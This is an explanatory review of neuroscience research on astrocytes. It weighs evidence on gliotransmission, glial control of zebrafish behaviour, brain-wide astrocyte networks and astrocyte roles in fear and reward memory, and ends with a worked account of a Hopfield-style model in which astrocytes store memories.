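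A model of a neuron can also score well on prediction without capturing what matters, just as someone could accurately forecast the volume and rhythm of a conversation without understanding a word. To test the model, researchers would have to put it in the neuron's place and see whether the animal could still do the task the neuron contributes to. For most of the brain, they don't yet know what that task is.

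## Do astrocytes take part in signalling and behaviour?

If astrocytes pass signals to neurons as well as feeding them, a count of neurons and synapses leaves out part of the signalling.

People who say that astrocytes matter may be making any of three claims. The first is that astrocytes are necessary, meaning that the brain fails without them, which is equally true of its blood supply. The second is that they modulate, meaning that they change how readily neurons fire or how strongly synapses act. The third is that they compute, meaning that they combine several inputs into a result the brain uses, such as a running count. Nobody disputes the first claim, but the other two are contested, and people often present evidence for modulation as evidence for computing.

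### How an astrocyte responds to a synapse

An astrocyte combines its inputs mainly through changes in calcium, whereas a neuron adds up voltages, as *The computational power of astrocyte mediated synaptic plasticity* (2012) explains. Astrocytes don't fire spikes, and each has far more synapses within reach than a typical neuron. *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs* (Imrie and Farhy-Tselnicker, 2025) reports that a rodent astrocyte associates closely with hundreds of thousands of synapses and a human one with millions.

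When a synapse is active, some of its neurotransmitter reaches receptors on an astrocyte's fine branches. *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* (Cheli, Angeliu and Paez, 2026) describes two ways these receptors raise calcium inside the cell. Some are channels that let calcium in as soon as they open. Others act more slowly, starting a chain of reactions that produces IP3, a small molecule that opens channels in the cell's internal calcium store. The rise in calcium may stay within a tiny stretch of one branch or spread through the whole cell.

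The astrocyte can then affect nearby synapses in several ways. It can take up more or less potassium, and the potassium left outside affects how easily neurons fire. It can change how it removes glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. The 2025 review *ASTROGLIA* reports that astrocytes absorb glutamate within milliseconds of its release. The astrocyte can also release chemicals of its own, a process called gliotransmission. These chemicals include glutamate, ATP and D-serine, which helps glutamate open NMDA receptors. They bind to receptors on neurons and make synapses stronger or weaker.

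Savtchouk and Volterra estimate in *Gliotransmission* (2018) that this signalling takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several minutes. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so gliotransmission is too slow to relay spikes one by one, but it could still change how neurons respond to later spikes.

### The dispute over gliotransmission

In 1999 Alfonso Araque and colleagues proposed the term "tripartite synapse" for the idea that a synapse has three working parts: the sending neuron, the receiving neuron, and an astrocyte that detects the signal and releases a chemical in response. The first evidence came from cells in a dish, where a rise in astrocytes' calcium led to activity in neurons. Critics objected that astrocytes grown in a dish switch on different genes from those in a brain. Supporters later reported similar effects in slices of brain tissue and in living animals. Araque, Carmignoto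 and colleagues (2014), in *Gliotransmitters Travel in Time and Space*, credited the discovery with a "paradigm shift", though they thought researchers were only beginning to understand what astrocytes do to synapses and networks.

In 2010 two groups tested whether long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense activity, depends on calcium in astrocytes. They studied the same connections in the hippocampus and got opposite answers. Henneberger and colleagues filled astrocytes with a chemical that holds their calcium steady, and nearby synapses stopped strengthening. Adding D-serine to the brain slice restored the effect, which suggests that the astrocytes had been supplying it.

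Agulhon and colleagues altered mice genetically instead. Some mice lacked IP3R2, the main channel that releases calcium from an astrocyte's internal store. Others had astrocytes with a foreign receptor, MrgA1, so that a drug could raise calcium in those cells alone. Neither removing the calcium rise nor forcing it affected long-term potentiation, which is hard to explain if astrocytes release transmitters when their calcium rises.

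One possible explanation is that calcium alone isn't enough to make astrocytes release gliotransmitters. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* (2012) suggests that release also requires inflammatory molecules, which may be too scarce in healthy tissue. Gliotransmission would then occur in diseased brains but only rarely in healthy ones.

The two sides set out their cases in paired papers in 2018. Todd Fiacco and Ken McCarthy, who had helped to produce the negative results, concluded that gliotransmission does not occur under physiological conditions. Savtchouk and Volterra replied that the altered mice were a poor test. Early studies of mice without IP3R2 had measured calcium mainly in the cell body and thick branches, where it is easiest to see. Later imaging showed that most of the activity consists of brief, local rises in the finest branches, which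 are closest to synapses, and that much of it continues without IP3R2. The mice had therefore lost less of their calcium signalling than the experimenters thought.

Savtchouk and Volterra also objected that the MrgA1 experiments stimulated astrocytes unnaturally. The drug kept calcium high through most of the cell for minutes, whereas natural calcium signals are short and scattered. In other experiments, repeated rises in calcium had made astrocytes release transmitter many times, while one long rise had made them release it only once.

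The sceptics answered that a long, steady rise in calcium should have drowned out the natural signals and so changed the synapses somehow. Savtchouk and Volterra replied that it was unclear whether the drug disturbed signals in the finest branches at all. Fiacco and McCarthy also pointed out that supporters had used crude stimulation themselves, which fits badly with the idea that gliotransmission needs a delicate pattern of calcium.

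That objection is fair, but crude methods don't all have the same effect. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* (2014) describes a study in which astrocytes released glutamate when researchers freed calcium directly inside them, but not when they activated MrgA1. The MrgA1 result therefore doesn't establish that astrocytes never release glutamate, and the result with freed calcium doesn't establish that they release it in an undisturbed brain.

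### A minority of astrocytes release glutamate

The sceptics also cited surveys of the genes active in astrocytes, which had not detected the genes for proteins called vesicular glutamate transporters (VGLUTs). Neurons use these proteins to load glutamate into the small sacs that release it.

De Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, found that only some astrocytes have the machinery to release glutamate. They combined eight existing datasets on gene activity in single cells, all including cells from the mouse hippocampus, and sorted the astrocytes into nine groups. In one group, the genes for VGLUT1 and other parts of the release machinery were active, along with the usual astrocyte genes. The same group appeared in data from the human hippocampus. A survey that averaged over many astrocytes could easily have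 missed it.

To look for glutamate release directly, the researchers gave astrocytes in mouse brain slices a protein that glows when glutamate reaches it. They silenced the neurons with drugs and stimulated the astrocytes through an artificial receptor. This stimulation raised calcium in every astrocyte tested in similar mice, but only 9 of 24 astrocytes reliably released glutamate. These nine released it in less than a second, from small spots on the cell.

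The group then tried a drug that acts on a receptor astrocytes naturally have, and 6 of 18 cells released glutamate. When they deleted that receptor from astrocytes, none of 20 cells did. When they deleted VGLUT1 and stimulated 23 cells through the artificial receptor, only three responded, all weakly.

This is strong evidence that some adult astrocytes can release glutamate much as neurons do. It may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since researchers who tested only a few astrocytes could have picked ones without the machinery. But the researchers had to apply a drug to the cells, so these recordings don't establish how often astrocytes release glutamate on their own.

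Deleting the transporters from astrocytes gives better evidence about normal conditions, because nobody has to stimulate the cells artificially. Synapses near an astrocyte without VGLUT1 strengthened less after intense activity than synapses near an intact one about 200 micrometres away, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Mice whose astrocytes lacked VGLUT1 also remembered a frightening place less well a day later. In the substantia nigra, a region involved in movement, deleting the related transporter VGLUT2 from astrocytes made excitatory signals to dopamine neurons more frequent, so the astrocytes' glutamate apparently suppresses those signals.

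### How a zebrafish gives up

The most complete account of astrocytes changing behaviour comes from zebrafish larvae. A larva tries to hold its position in moving water by swimming in the direction its surroundings appear to move. Researchers fix the larva in gel with its tail free and project moving stripes beneath it. The larva keeps swimming as long as flicking its tail shifts the stripes the way real swimming would. If the researchers stop the stripes from responding to its tail, the larva struggles harder at first and then stops swimming for tens of seconds.

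Mu and colleagues (2019) found that norepinephrine neurons in a fish's hindbrain fire when its swimming fails. Radial astroglia, fish cells that resemble mammalian astrocytes, respond to the norepinephrine with a rise in calcium that builds up as failures accumulate. The rise in calcium then activates neurons that suppress swimming. Artificially activating the glia was enough to make a fish stop swimming, and blocking the glia's response to norepinephrine made fish less likely to give up.

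That left open how glia affect the neurons that control swimming. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the route:

1. Failed swims make norepinephrine neurons fire.
2. Norepinephrine binds to α1 receptors on the astroglia, and their calcium rises.
3. The astroglia release ATP, which cells use as a signal as well as an energy carrier.
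4. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP into adenosine.
5. Adenosine activates neurons in the lateral medulla, part of the hindbrain.
6. Those neurons suppress swimming.

To test the route, the researchers gave 14 fish a drug that blocks α1 receptors. These fish spent less time passive than 16 untreated ones but struggled just as hard. Blocking β receptors, another type of norepinephrine receptor, weakened the struggling instead. Norepinephrine therefore seems to cause the extra effort by a fast route and the giving up by a slower one that runs through the glia.

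Fluorescent sensors showed that ATP outside the cells rose shortly after calcium rose in the glia. Activity in neurons didn't reliably predict the rise in ATP. Because a drug that blocks α1 receptors could also act on other cells, the group bred fish whose astroglia had an extra pump that removes calcium. These fish released less ATP when swimming failed and stayed passive for less time, but otherwise behaved much like their siblings. Activating the glia raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons.

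Blocking one of the adenosine-producing enzymes reduced giving up in 16 fish, compared with 16 controls. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also reduced giving up but had no clear effect on how often the fish struggled. In five fish, caffeine made the neurons in the lateral medulla less active after failed swims.

Each of these experiments has weaknesses. Caffeine has other effects, and it didn't completely silence the neurons in the lateral medulla, so there may be a second route to those neurons. The researchers also artificially activated glia across large areas of the brain. But all the results together would be hard to explain without the glia, which are necessary for one particular change in behaviour. Fish with the extra calcium pump can still swim, so their neurons aren't simply failing for lack of support.

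The result supports gliotransmission in the broad sense of glia releasing chemicals that act on neurons. It doesn't settle the narrower dispute about whether astrocytes release glutamate from sacs as neurons do.

### The same route in mice

Norepinephrine also weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus. Most researchers had assumed that it acts directly on neurons, according to *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* (Wahis and Holt, 2021). *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption. *Science* published the work in 2025 as a companion to the zebrafish study.

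They deleted the relevant α1 receptor from neurons in one group of mice and from astrocytes in another, then added norepinephrine to slices of the hippocampus. The synapses weakened as usual when the receptor was missing from neurons, but norepinephrine had no effect on them when the receptor was missing from astrocytes. The first result alone would not be very convincing, because the treated neurons still had about half as much of the intact gene as untreated cells. The second result is much harder to explain if norepinephrine acts directly on neurons.

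The rest of the route is similar to the one in zebrafish. Norepinephrine lost its effect when the group destroyed the adenosine in the slice, and in mice that lacked an enzyme needed to make adenosine. But the last step differs, because adenosine in the fish excites neurons that suppress swimming, while in the mouse hippocampus it acts on the terminals of the sending neurons and makes them less likely to release neurotransmitter.

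Three methods of suppressing calcium in astrocytes removed most but not all of norepinephrine's effect. The group thinks this is because none of the methods suppressed calcium completely. They acknowledge that the remaining 20 to 30 per cent could instead come from norepinephrine acting directly on neurons, but the effect disappeared completely when astrocytes lacked the receptor, which counts against that explanation. The study shows that astrocytes modulate one kind of synapse in brain slices. It didn't test whether the mice behave differently as a result.

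In another companion *Science* paper of 2025, Guttenplan and colleagues found that a chemical signal related to norepinephrine allows fruit fly astrocytes to respond to other neurotransmitters that otherwise have little effect on them. Altering this mechanism changed both neuronal activity and behaviour in the flies, and mammalian astrocytes have a similar mechanism. An experimenter who applies a neurotransmitter without this signal might wrongly conclude that astrocytes can't detect it, which could account for some of the disagreement over gliotransmission.

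There is also some direct evidence about behaviour in mice. Imrie and Farhy-Tselnicker describe a tool called AstroLight, which marks astrocytes that have high calcium while a blue light is on. Researchers used it in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, to mark astrocytes that became active as mice learned that a cue predicted a reward. When the researchers later stimulated the marked cells, the mice responded differently to the cue.

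These experiments are difficult to interpret because the stimulation may not resemble anything astrocytes normally undergo. Imrie and Farhy-Tselnicker cite a finding that a widely used artificial receptor causes a strong but brief rise in calcium, followed by a long period of weaker calcium signals than normal. An experiment meant to activate astrocytes could therefore weaken their calcium signals for most of its duration.

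### Networks that reach across the brain

Gap junctions connect astrocytes to each other, as they do some neurons. *Astroglial networking contributes to neurometabolic coupling* (2013) explains that the junctions between astrocytes let through many kinds of small molecule, including ions, glucose, glutamate and IP3. Researchers had already found groups of hundreds to thousands of connected astrocytes, reaching millimetres in size. They usually injected dye into a slice of brain and saw how far it spread, so they couldn't follow a network beyond the edge of the slice.

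Melissa Cooper and colleagues traced these networks through whole mouse brains in a study that *Nature* published in April 2026. The Transmitter's *Astrocyte networks span large swaths of brain* describes the method. A virus gave astrocytes in a chosen region an enzyme attached to the main protein of their gap junctions. The enzyme added a chemical tag, biotin, to whatever passed through the junctions. The mice drank water containing biotin for a week. The researchers then stained the tag, made the brains transparent and imaged them in three dimensions.

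Some networks stayed within one hemisphere of the brain, while others spanned both. Some networks linked regions that neurons do not connect. In mice whose astrocytes lacked gap junctions, the networks largely disappeared, according to NYU Langone Health's *Discovery offers new view of how the brain communicates* (2026).

The researchers also trimmed mice's whiskers every other day for four weeks, which reduced input to the region of cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The astrocyte network from that region shrank by about half and connected to different places, according to The Transmitter's *The silent majority*. Such changes may take time to develop. In *Activity dependent modulation of glial gap junction coupling in the thalamus* (2024), whisker trimming did not change the number of connected glial cells in the thalamus of young mice after one or two days.

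These findings are good evidence of physical connections that a map of neurons would not include. When the work first appeared as a preprint, two outside scientists wanted further checks. Ciaran Murphy-Royal asked whether the networks would look larger if the mice drank biotin for longer. Anna Orr wanted proof that the virus had not infected the distant cells, because infected cells would have made their own tags. The result in mice without gap junctions partly addresses Orr's concern, since a virus shouldn't need gap junctions to spread.

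The study doesn't establish that the networks carry information. The researchers don't yet know which molecules move through them, and the networks might serve to distribute fuel. In earlier work on mice with a form of glaucoma, Cooper found that astrocytes moved energy supplies from a healthy optic nerve to a damaged one. A supply network could also link only certain regions, and it might well shrink when a region receives less input and needs less energy.

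Tagging molecules for a week also reveals nothing about how fast they travel. The time a molecule takes to diffuse along a line is roughly the distance squared, divided by twice its diffusion rate. For a small molecule that has to cover 5 millimetres at 300 square micrometres per second, a plausible rate inside a cell:

(5,000)² ÷ (2 × 300) ≈ 42,000 seconds, or about 12 hours

Passing through the junctions between astrocytes would slow the signal further. Astrocytes could send a signal much faster if a rise in calcium in one cell triggered a rise in the next. Researchers have observed such waves, but sceptics doubt that these waves travel between astrocytes in healthy tissue. Nobody yet knows whether the astrocyte networks found in mice link the same regions in people.

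### Do astrocytes compute?

The title of Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) claims more than these experiments show. When a zebrafish gives up, neurons detect that swimming has failed and neurons stop the tail, with glia acting between these two steps. But the glia do more than relay the signal, because their calcium builds up over repeated failures.

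A leaky counter does the same kind of thing. Suppose a program updates a total once a second:

new total = 0.9 × old total + number of failed swims in the last second

The fish gives up when the total passes 6. If it fails once every second, it gives up after nine seconds. If it fails once every two seconds, the total never gets above about 5.3, so the fish keeps trying. The numbers are invented, but they show how a cell can distinguish persistent failure from occasional failure just by accumulating a signal and slowly losing it.

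This is computing in the ordinary sense of the word, because the glia combine many events into one quantity that affects what the animal does. The computation is very simple, and a few neurons or a line of code could perform it. Some of the accumulation might happen outside the glia, if norepinephrine lingers in the fluid between cells.

Evidence for anything more elaborate is weaker. Squires and Park (2025), in *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, describe an experiment in which researchers worked out a mouse's location more accurately from the activity of neurons and astrocytes in its hippocampus than from the neurons alone. The astrocytes' activity must therefore have contained information that was missing from the recorded neurons, but that information could have come from unrecorded neurons. The experiment also doesn't show that the mouse's brain uses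 this information.

Speed limits what astrocytes could compute.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Removing glutamate after a synapse releases it | Milliseconds |
| Releasing glutamate, in a minority of mouse astrocytes | Less than a second |
| Stopping a zebrafish during sustained firing of its norepinephrine neurons | A few seconds |
| Weakening synapses in a mouse slice once norepinephrine fibres start to fire | Up to 20 seconds |
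| Keeping a zebrafish passive | Tens of seconds |
| Changing a long-range astrocyte network | Observed after four weeks |

A person can recognise a face in well under a second. Most of these processes are too slow to contribute during that time, although they could affect how well neurons do the task by changing the neurons' state beforehand. Astrocytes are better suited to tasks that involve tracking the recent past, such as deciding when to stop trying.

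How much an astrocyte could compute also depends on whether its many branches work independently. Squires and Park cite experiments in which hippocampal astrocytes responded to activity at a single synapse, and others in which they responded when several synapses were active together. If each branch processed its own inputs and adjusted its own synapses, one astrocyte could do many small computations at once. The response to norepinephrine is much less selective. In Lefton and colleagues' slices, calcium rose throughout nearly every astrocyte in view, which a model could represent with a single number for a whole group of synapses. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a broad signal might still have different local effects, because the enzymes that make adenosine and the receptors that detect it may vary from place to place.

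The usual tools for controlling astrocytes change calcium throughout the cell, often in thousands of cells at once. Researchers can use these tools to show that astrocytes affect a circuit, but to find out whether an astrocyte's branches compute separately, they would need to change calcium in only one branch.

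## Do astrocytes hold part of a memory?

The glia that make a zebrafish give up keep a record of its failed swims for only seconds. If astrocytes also kept the content of memories for days or years, a model of the brain built from neurons and synaptic weights would be missing part of what the brain had learned. Since 2024, several groups have found astrocytes that become active along with a particular memory and affect whether a mouse can recall it, but none has yet shown that the astrocytes store what the mouse remembers.

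### How engram experiments work

An engram is the set of cells that an experience changes and whose reactivation brings back the memory. To find these cells, researchers use *Fos*, a gene that switches on in recently active cells. They alter mice so that any cell in which *Fos* switches on during a chosen period starts making an extra protein and keeps making it. A drug starts this period, which typically lasts a few hours. The extra protein can be a fluorescent label that shows where the cells are, or a receptor that lets researchers switch the cells on or off later.

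Most of these experiments test fear memories. A mouse receives a few mild shocks in a chamber, and if it remembers them, it freezes when it returns the next day. *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes two experiments that supported the idea that neurons hold memories. In 2009 Sheena Josselyn's group destroyed the neurons that fear learning had recruited, and the mice lost the memory. Destroying a similar number of random neurons had no effect. In 2012 Steve Ramirez and colleagues reactivated neurons linked to a fear memory, and the mice froze in a place where they had never been shocked.

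### Astrocytes that trigger recall

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Williamson and colleagues from Benjamin Deneen's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine applied this method to astrocytes in the hippocampus. Neurons also switch on *Fos*, and *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry* describes how the team avoided labelling them. The mice made one enzyme only in astrocytes, and only after a dose of the drug tamoxifen. A virus carried the gene for a second enzyme, which a cell could make only if it contained the first enzyme and had switched on *Fos*. The second enzyme turned on a red label, so a red cell had to be an astrocyte that had recently been active.

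About 90 minutes after the shocks, 2 to 3 per cent of astrocytes in the hippocampus had switched on *Fos*, according to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*. The label accumulated over the whole experiment and marked 10 to 20 per cent of astrocytes in two parts of the hippocampus, so some labelled cells may have responded to something other than the shocks. Synapses of engram neurons surrounded the labelled astrocytes.

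When the researchers activated the labelled astrocytes in a neutral place, the mice froze. Activating other astrocytes had no effect on behaviour. The researchers then deleted the gene NFIA, whose protein helps to control other genes, from the astrocytes that had been active during learning. Baylor College of Medicine reported that these mice no longer recalled the shocks but could recall other memories. When the researchers activated the engram neurons directly, the mice did recall the shocks.

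That last result is the most informative about storage. Whatever the deletion did to the astrocytes, the neurons kept enough of the memory to produce the fear response, so the mice seem to have lost access to the memory rather than the memory itself. Josselyn, who was not involved, compared the astrocytes to a pointer meaning "Look here for the engram." A pointer can be specific to one memory without containing any of it. An astrocyte acts mainly on the synapses around it, so activating the astrocytes near one engram would favour that engram.

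The group also deleted *Fos* itself from astrocytes, which reduced both the strengthening of synapses and later recall. Yongjie Yang of Tufts University pointed out that this deletion came before the mice learned anything, so it may have made the astrocytes less healthy in general. That objection applies less to the NFIA experiment, because the mice kept their other memories. Deneen said in Popular Science's *‘Swiss army knife’ of the brain* that his laboratory was still "struggling with" how the findings fit the standard account of engrams.

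### A fright that primes astrocytes for days

Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, looked for active astrocytes across the whole mouse brain. They let the mice explore the chamber for three days before the shocks so that it was familiar. Conditioning labelled hardly more astrocytes in these mice than in mice that had no shocks, although many neurons switched on *Fos*. Returning to the chamber a day later labelled more than 30 times as many astrocytes as conditioning had, particularly in the amygdala, a region important for fear. When the group measured gene activity in single cells at a single moment, the difference was only about twofold. They attribute the discrepancy to the labelling method, which adds up activity over several hours.

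Recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and it fades unless the brain stabilises it again. The group proposes that astrocytes help with this in the following way:

1. The shocks trigger a release of norepinephrine in the amygdala. Calcium rises in the astrocytes, as does cAMP, another signalling molecule, but few of them switch on *Fos*.
2. Over the next day, some astrocytes make more of two norepinephrine receptors, α1 and β1. Activity of the β1 gene roughly doubles within 90 minutes, stays high for three days and is back to normal by day 14.
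3. When the mouse returns to the chamber, its engram neurons fire again. Norepinephrine also rises and takes 13.5 minutes to fall by half, compared with 4.3 minutes after a shock.
4. Astrocytes that receive both signals switch on *Fos* and make more IGFBP2, a protein that they release and that affects synapses.
5. The engram becomes more stable, so the mouse still remembers the next time.

The evidence for the fourth step is good. The researchers artificially activated neurons in the amygdala, norepinephrine neurons in the brainstem, or both. Activating either group alone labelled few astrocytes, but activating both together labelled many. The astrocytes therefore respond mainly when the two signals coincide, which is a simple kind of computing. The number of astrocytes that responded to recall was highest one day after the shocks and then declined.

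| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Silenced norepinephrine neurons, amygdala neurons or only engram neurons during the first recall | Fewer labelled astrocytes |
| Deleted the α1 or the β1 receptor from amygdala astrocytes | Fewer labelled astrocytes |
| Dampened receptor signalling in the astrocytes labelled at the first recall | Less freezing at the second recall (11 mice, 13 controls) |
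| Blocked IGFBP2 after each daily recall for five days | Less freezing |
| Added β1 receptors to astrocytes | About three times as many labelled astrocytes |
| Added β1 receptors, then gave one shock | Normal freezing at the first recall, more at the second (13 mice in each group) |
| Added β1 receptors, then gave three shocks | Normal freezing in the shock chamber, more in a different chamber (14 mice, 13 controls) |

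Mice with extra receptors had about as many engram neurons as other mice, but those neurons were more active when the mice froze in the wrong chamber. Strengthening the astrocytes' response made the fear last longer but also made it less precise.

Dewa and colleagues conclude that the astrocytes probably don't encode the experience, because interfering with them left the first recall unchanged. The experiment that dampened receptor signalling is weak evidence for this, because the dampening protein appeared only in cells that had already been active in the first recall, so it could not have affected that recall. The experiment with extra receptors is better evidence, because the receptors were in place before the shocks and still made no difference until the second recall. The researchers suggest that the astrocytes carry an "eligibility trace", a temporary mark that makes a circuit ready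 to change if the same thing happens again. The mark would only need to register that something alarming happened recently in this part of the brain, while the neurons record what it was.

Williamson's group found many active astrocytes after learning, whereas Dewa's group found few. *Beyond neurons* (Bakr and Salama, 2026) attributes the difference to the three days Dewa's mice spent exploring the chamber beforehand. Dewa's group tested this idea by giving shocks to mice that had never seen the chamber, and *Fos* switched on in astrocytes across much of the brain, including the hippocampus. Some of the astrocytes labelled in Williamson's study may therefore have been responding to an unfamiliar place. That wouldn't explain why activating them made mice freeze, but it leaves more doubt about what the label marked.

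### Amygdala astrocytes and the expression of fear

In *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, Bukalo, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured calcium in amygdala astrocytes while mice learned to fear a sound. Three times, they played a 30-second noise that ended with a shock. During this training, the astrocytes' calcium rose in response to the shock but not the noise. The next day, it rose in response to the noise. As the researchers kept playing the noise without a shock, the mice gradually stopped freezing (a process called extinction) and the astrocytes' response shrank. The freezing and the astrocytes' response both came back when the mice returned to the chamber where they had been shocked.

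To test whether the calcium mattered, the researchers gave astrocytes an engineered receptor. A drug that acts on this receptor caused a brief surge of calcium, then a lull of at least two hours. Half an hour after the injection, even a shock produced almost no calcium response, so the researchers used the drug to suppress calcium signals. Mice that received it before hearing the noise again froze less than controls (11 mice, 9 controls). A different receptor that increased calcium signals made mice freeze more (12 mice, 9 controls). Both treatments made extinction less effective.

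The drug had no effect on memory when the researchers gave it before training or immediately after. The mice apparently learned to fear the noise normally even though their amygdala astrocytes could hardly respond to the shock. This is evidence against the idea that the memory forms through calcium signals in those astrocytes, but it doesn't rule out slower chemical changes or storage in another region.

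Recordings from neurons suggest that astrocytes help them express what they have learned. Suppressing astrocyte calcium reduced the number of amygdala neurons that became more active when the noise played. The group estimated that each neuron also carried about a third less information about whether the noise was playing. In mice whose astrocytes had an extra pump that removes calcium, neurons that send signals from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex also responded less.

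In the University of Arizona statement *The brain cells long called 'support' found to be critical for aversive*, Halladay went further, saying that astrocytes "encode and maintain neural fear signaling". A computer program could detect from astrocyte activity when the noise was playing, but that would also be possible if neurons stored the association and the astrocytes only reacted to the neurons.

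The 2026 study from Ramirez's laboratory at Boston University raises the same problem. *Your brain's support cells keep their own time* (Hunterton, 2026) reports that Ryan Senne and colleagues found ordered waves of rising calcium in astrocytes during a fear memory. The same waves came back when a mouse returned to the place where it had been frightened, but not when it was in a new place. A repeating order is more specific than a general rise in calcium, and would be expected if astrocytes stored a sequence. It would also be expected if engram neurons fired in the same order each time and activated the astrocytes next to them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to disturb the order in the astrocytes alone and see whether the memory changed.

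The finding about the engineered receptor also complicates the Baylor study, which activated astrocytes with the same general technique. If the receptor in that study had the same effect as the one in the amygdala, calcium activity in the labelled astrocytes would have surged and then gone quiet, and the interpretation of the freezing would depend on whether it happened during the surge or the quiet period.

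### Fear is not the same as a memory

A mouse may freeze because it remembers a shock or because something has made it afraid. Yamao and Matsui (2024), in *Astrocytic determinant of the fate of long‐term memory*, used light to activate astrocytes in the amygdala, and this alone produced aversive behaviour. Using a different light-sensitive protein reduced fear and also kept an old fear memory from fading over three weeks. Ciaran Murphy-Royal's group at the University of Montreal reduced the receptors for a stress signal on amygdala astrocytes, and the mice walked to the edge of a raised platform and looked over.

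Experiments with rewards avoid this difficulty. Marta Navarrete's group used its AstroLight tool to label active astrocytes in mice that were learning to find sugar water at two dispensers. Brzostowicki reports that reactivating the labelled astrocytes strengthened the mice's preference for their favourite dispenser, while silencing them made the mice visit the two more evenly. Navarrete concludes that astrocytes are "necessary and also sufficient for memory". But the mice already had a favourite, so reactivation could have strengthened that preference by making them keener on sugar or making their existing memory easier to retrieve, even if the astrocytes held no information about which dispenser it was.

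Showing that a memory depends on astrocytes is even weaker evidence that they store it. *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory* (Meron Asher and Goshen, 2025) reviews many ways to impair memory by interfering with astrocytes. One is to stop them from breaking down glycogen, the brain's main energy reserve, which astrocytes turn into lactate for neurons to use as fuel. In several experiments, injecting lactate restored the memory. Lactate contains no information about what the animal learned, so in those cases the astrocytes must have been supplying something the memory needed, while its content was elsewhere.

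### A theory of how astrocytes could store memories

The experiments do not show how an astrocyte could hold a memory. The most detailed proposal is a mathematical model in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023), which extends a model that John Hopfield published in 1982. *PNAS* published a version of the paper in 2025.

A Hopfield network stores patterns and completes them from fragments. It has N units, each with a value x of +1 (active) or −1 (silent), and a weight between every pair. To store a set of patterns, in which ξᵢ is the value of unit i, the network adds up one product per pattern:

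wᵢⱼ = sum over all patterns of ξᵢ × ξⱼ

Each unit then repeatedly takes the sign of its total input, the sum of wᵢⱼ × xⱼ over all the other units. Suppose a network of three units stores the single pattern (+1, −1, +1). The weights are w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = +1 and w₂₃ = −1. If the network starts from the damaged version (+1, −1, −1), the input to unit 3 is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 2. This is positive, so unit 3 flips to +1, which restores the pattern.

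Storing more patterns causes interference. When a network of N units recalls one of K random patterns, the correct pattern contributes about N to each unit's input, and the others together contribute a random amount, typically about √(K × N). With 1,000 units and 140 patterns, the correct pattern contributes about 1,000 and the others typically contribute about 370. Beyond about 0.14 patterns per unit, errors start to cause further errors and recall collapses.

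A network can hold more patterns if more than two units interact at a time. Krotov and Hopfield described such networks in 2016 and called them dense associative memories. If units interact in fours, the correct pattern contributes about N³ and the interference is only about √(15 × K × N³), so capacity grows in proportion to N³ instead of N. If the signal has to exceed the interference by the same margin as before, 1,000 units could hold roughly nine million patterns.

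The biological difficulty is that a synapse joins two neurons, not four. Kozachkov and colleagues propose that an astrocyte makes up the difference. In their model each synapse has a branch of the same astrocyte wrapped around it, and calcium can pass between branches:

Neuron: τₙ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ g(sᵢⱼ) φⱼ

Synapse: τₛ dsᵢⱼ/dt = −α sᵢⱼ + φᵢφⱼ + ψ(pᵢⱼ)

Astrocyte branch: τₚ dpᵢⱼ/dt = −γ pᵢⱼ + Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗ ψ(pₖₗ) + g(sᵢⱼ)

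Here xᵢ is a neuron's voltage and φᵢ its firing rate, sᵢⱼ is the state of a synapse and g(sᵢⱼ) its effective strength, and pᵢⱼ is the calcium in the branch around that synapse, with ψ(pᵢⱼ) its effect. The τs set how slowly each part changes, and α and γ how quickly synapses and branches return to rest. T describes how strongly calcium in one branch affects another. If α and γ are zero, the synapses and branches stop changing when

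g(sᵢⱼ) = Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗ φₖφₗ

The strength of the synapse between neurons i and j now depends on what every other pair of neurons, k and l, is doing. Putting this into the first equation gives an input to each neuron that multiplies the firing rates of three others, so neurons interact in fours. The memories are in T, that is, in the routes calcium takes through the astrocyte:

Tᵢⱼₖₗ = sum over all patterns of ξᵢ × ξⱼ × ξₖ × ξₗ

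The network has N neurons, N² synapses and N² branches, so its number of working parts grows roughly as N² when N is large. Its capacity is proportional to N³, so the number of memories per part grows in proportion to N. In an earlier design that used extra neurons to get the same kind of interaction, the number of memories per part stayed constant as the network grew.

This capacity depends on adjustable connections within the astrocyte, because each stored bit needs something adjustable to hold it. Kozachkov and colleagues calculate that if each branch has r adjustable connections to other branches, the network can store about r × N patterns. To hold nine million patterns with 1,000 neurons, each of the million branches would need about 9,000 connections, and learning would have to set each one separately. One astrocyte can reach about a million synapses. If the branches don't communicate,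 capacity grows only in proportion to N, as in an ordinary Hopfield network.

Nobody has shown that real astrocytes meet these conditions. The storage rule connects every branch directly to every other, and the proof that the network always settles on a stored pattern needs symmetrical connections throughout. Some other requirements look hard to satisfy:

- Learning must change how easily calcium, or some other molecule, passes between two particular branches, and the change must last as long as the memory.
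- About half the non-zero entries in T would be negative for random patterns, meaning that calcium in one branch lowers it in another. Simple diffusion can't do that.
- The stored patterns don't depend on how fast calcium moves, but the time needed to recall them does, and most calcium signals in astrocytes are too slow for split-second recognition.

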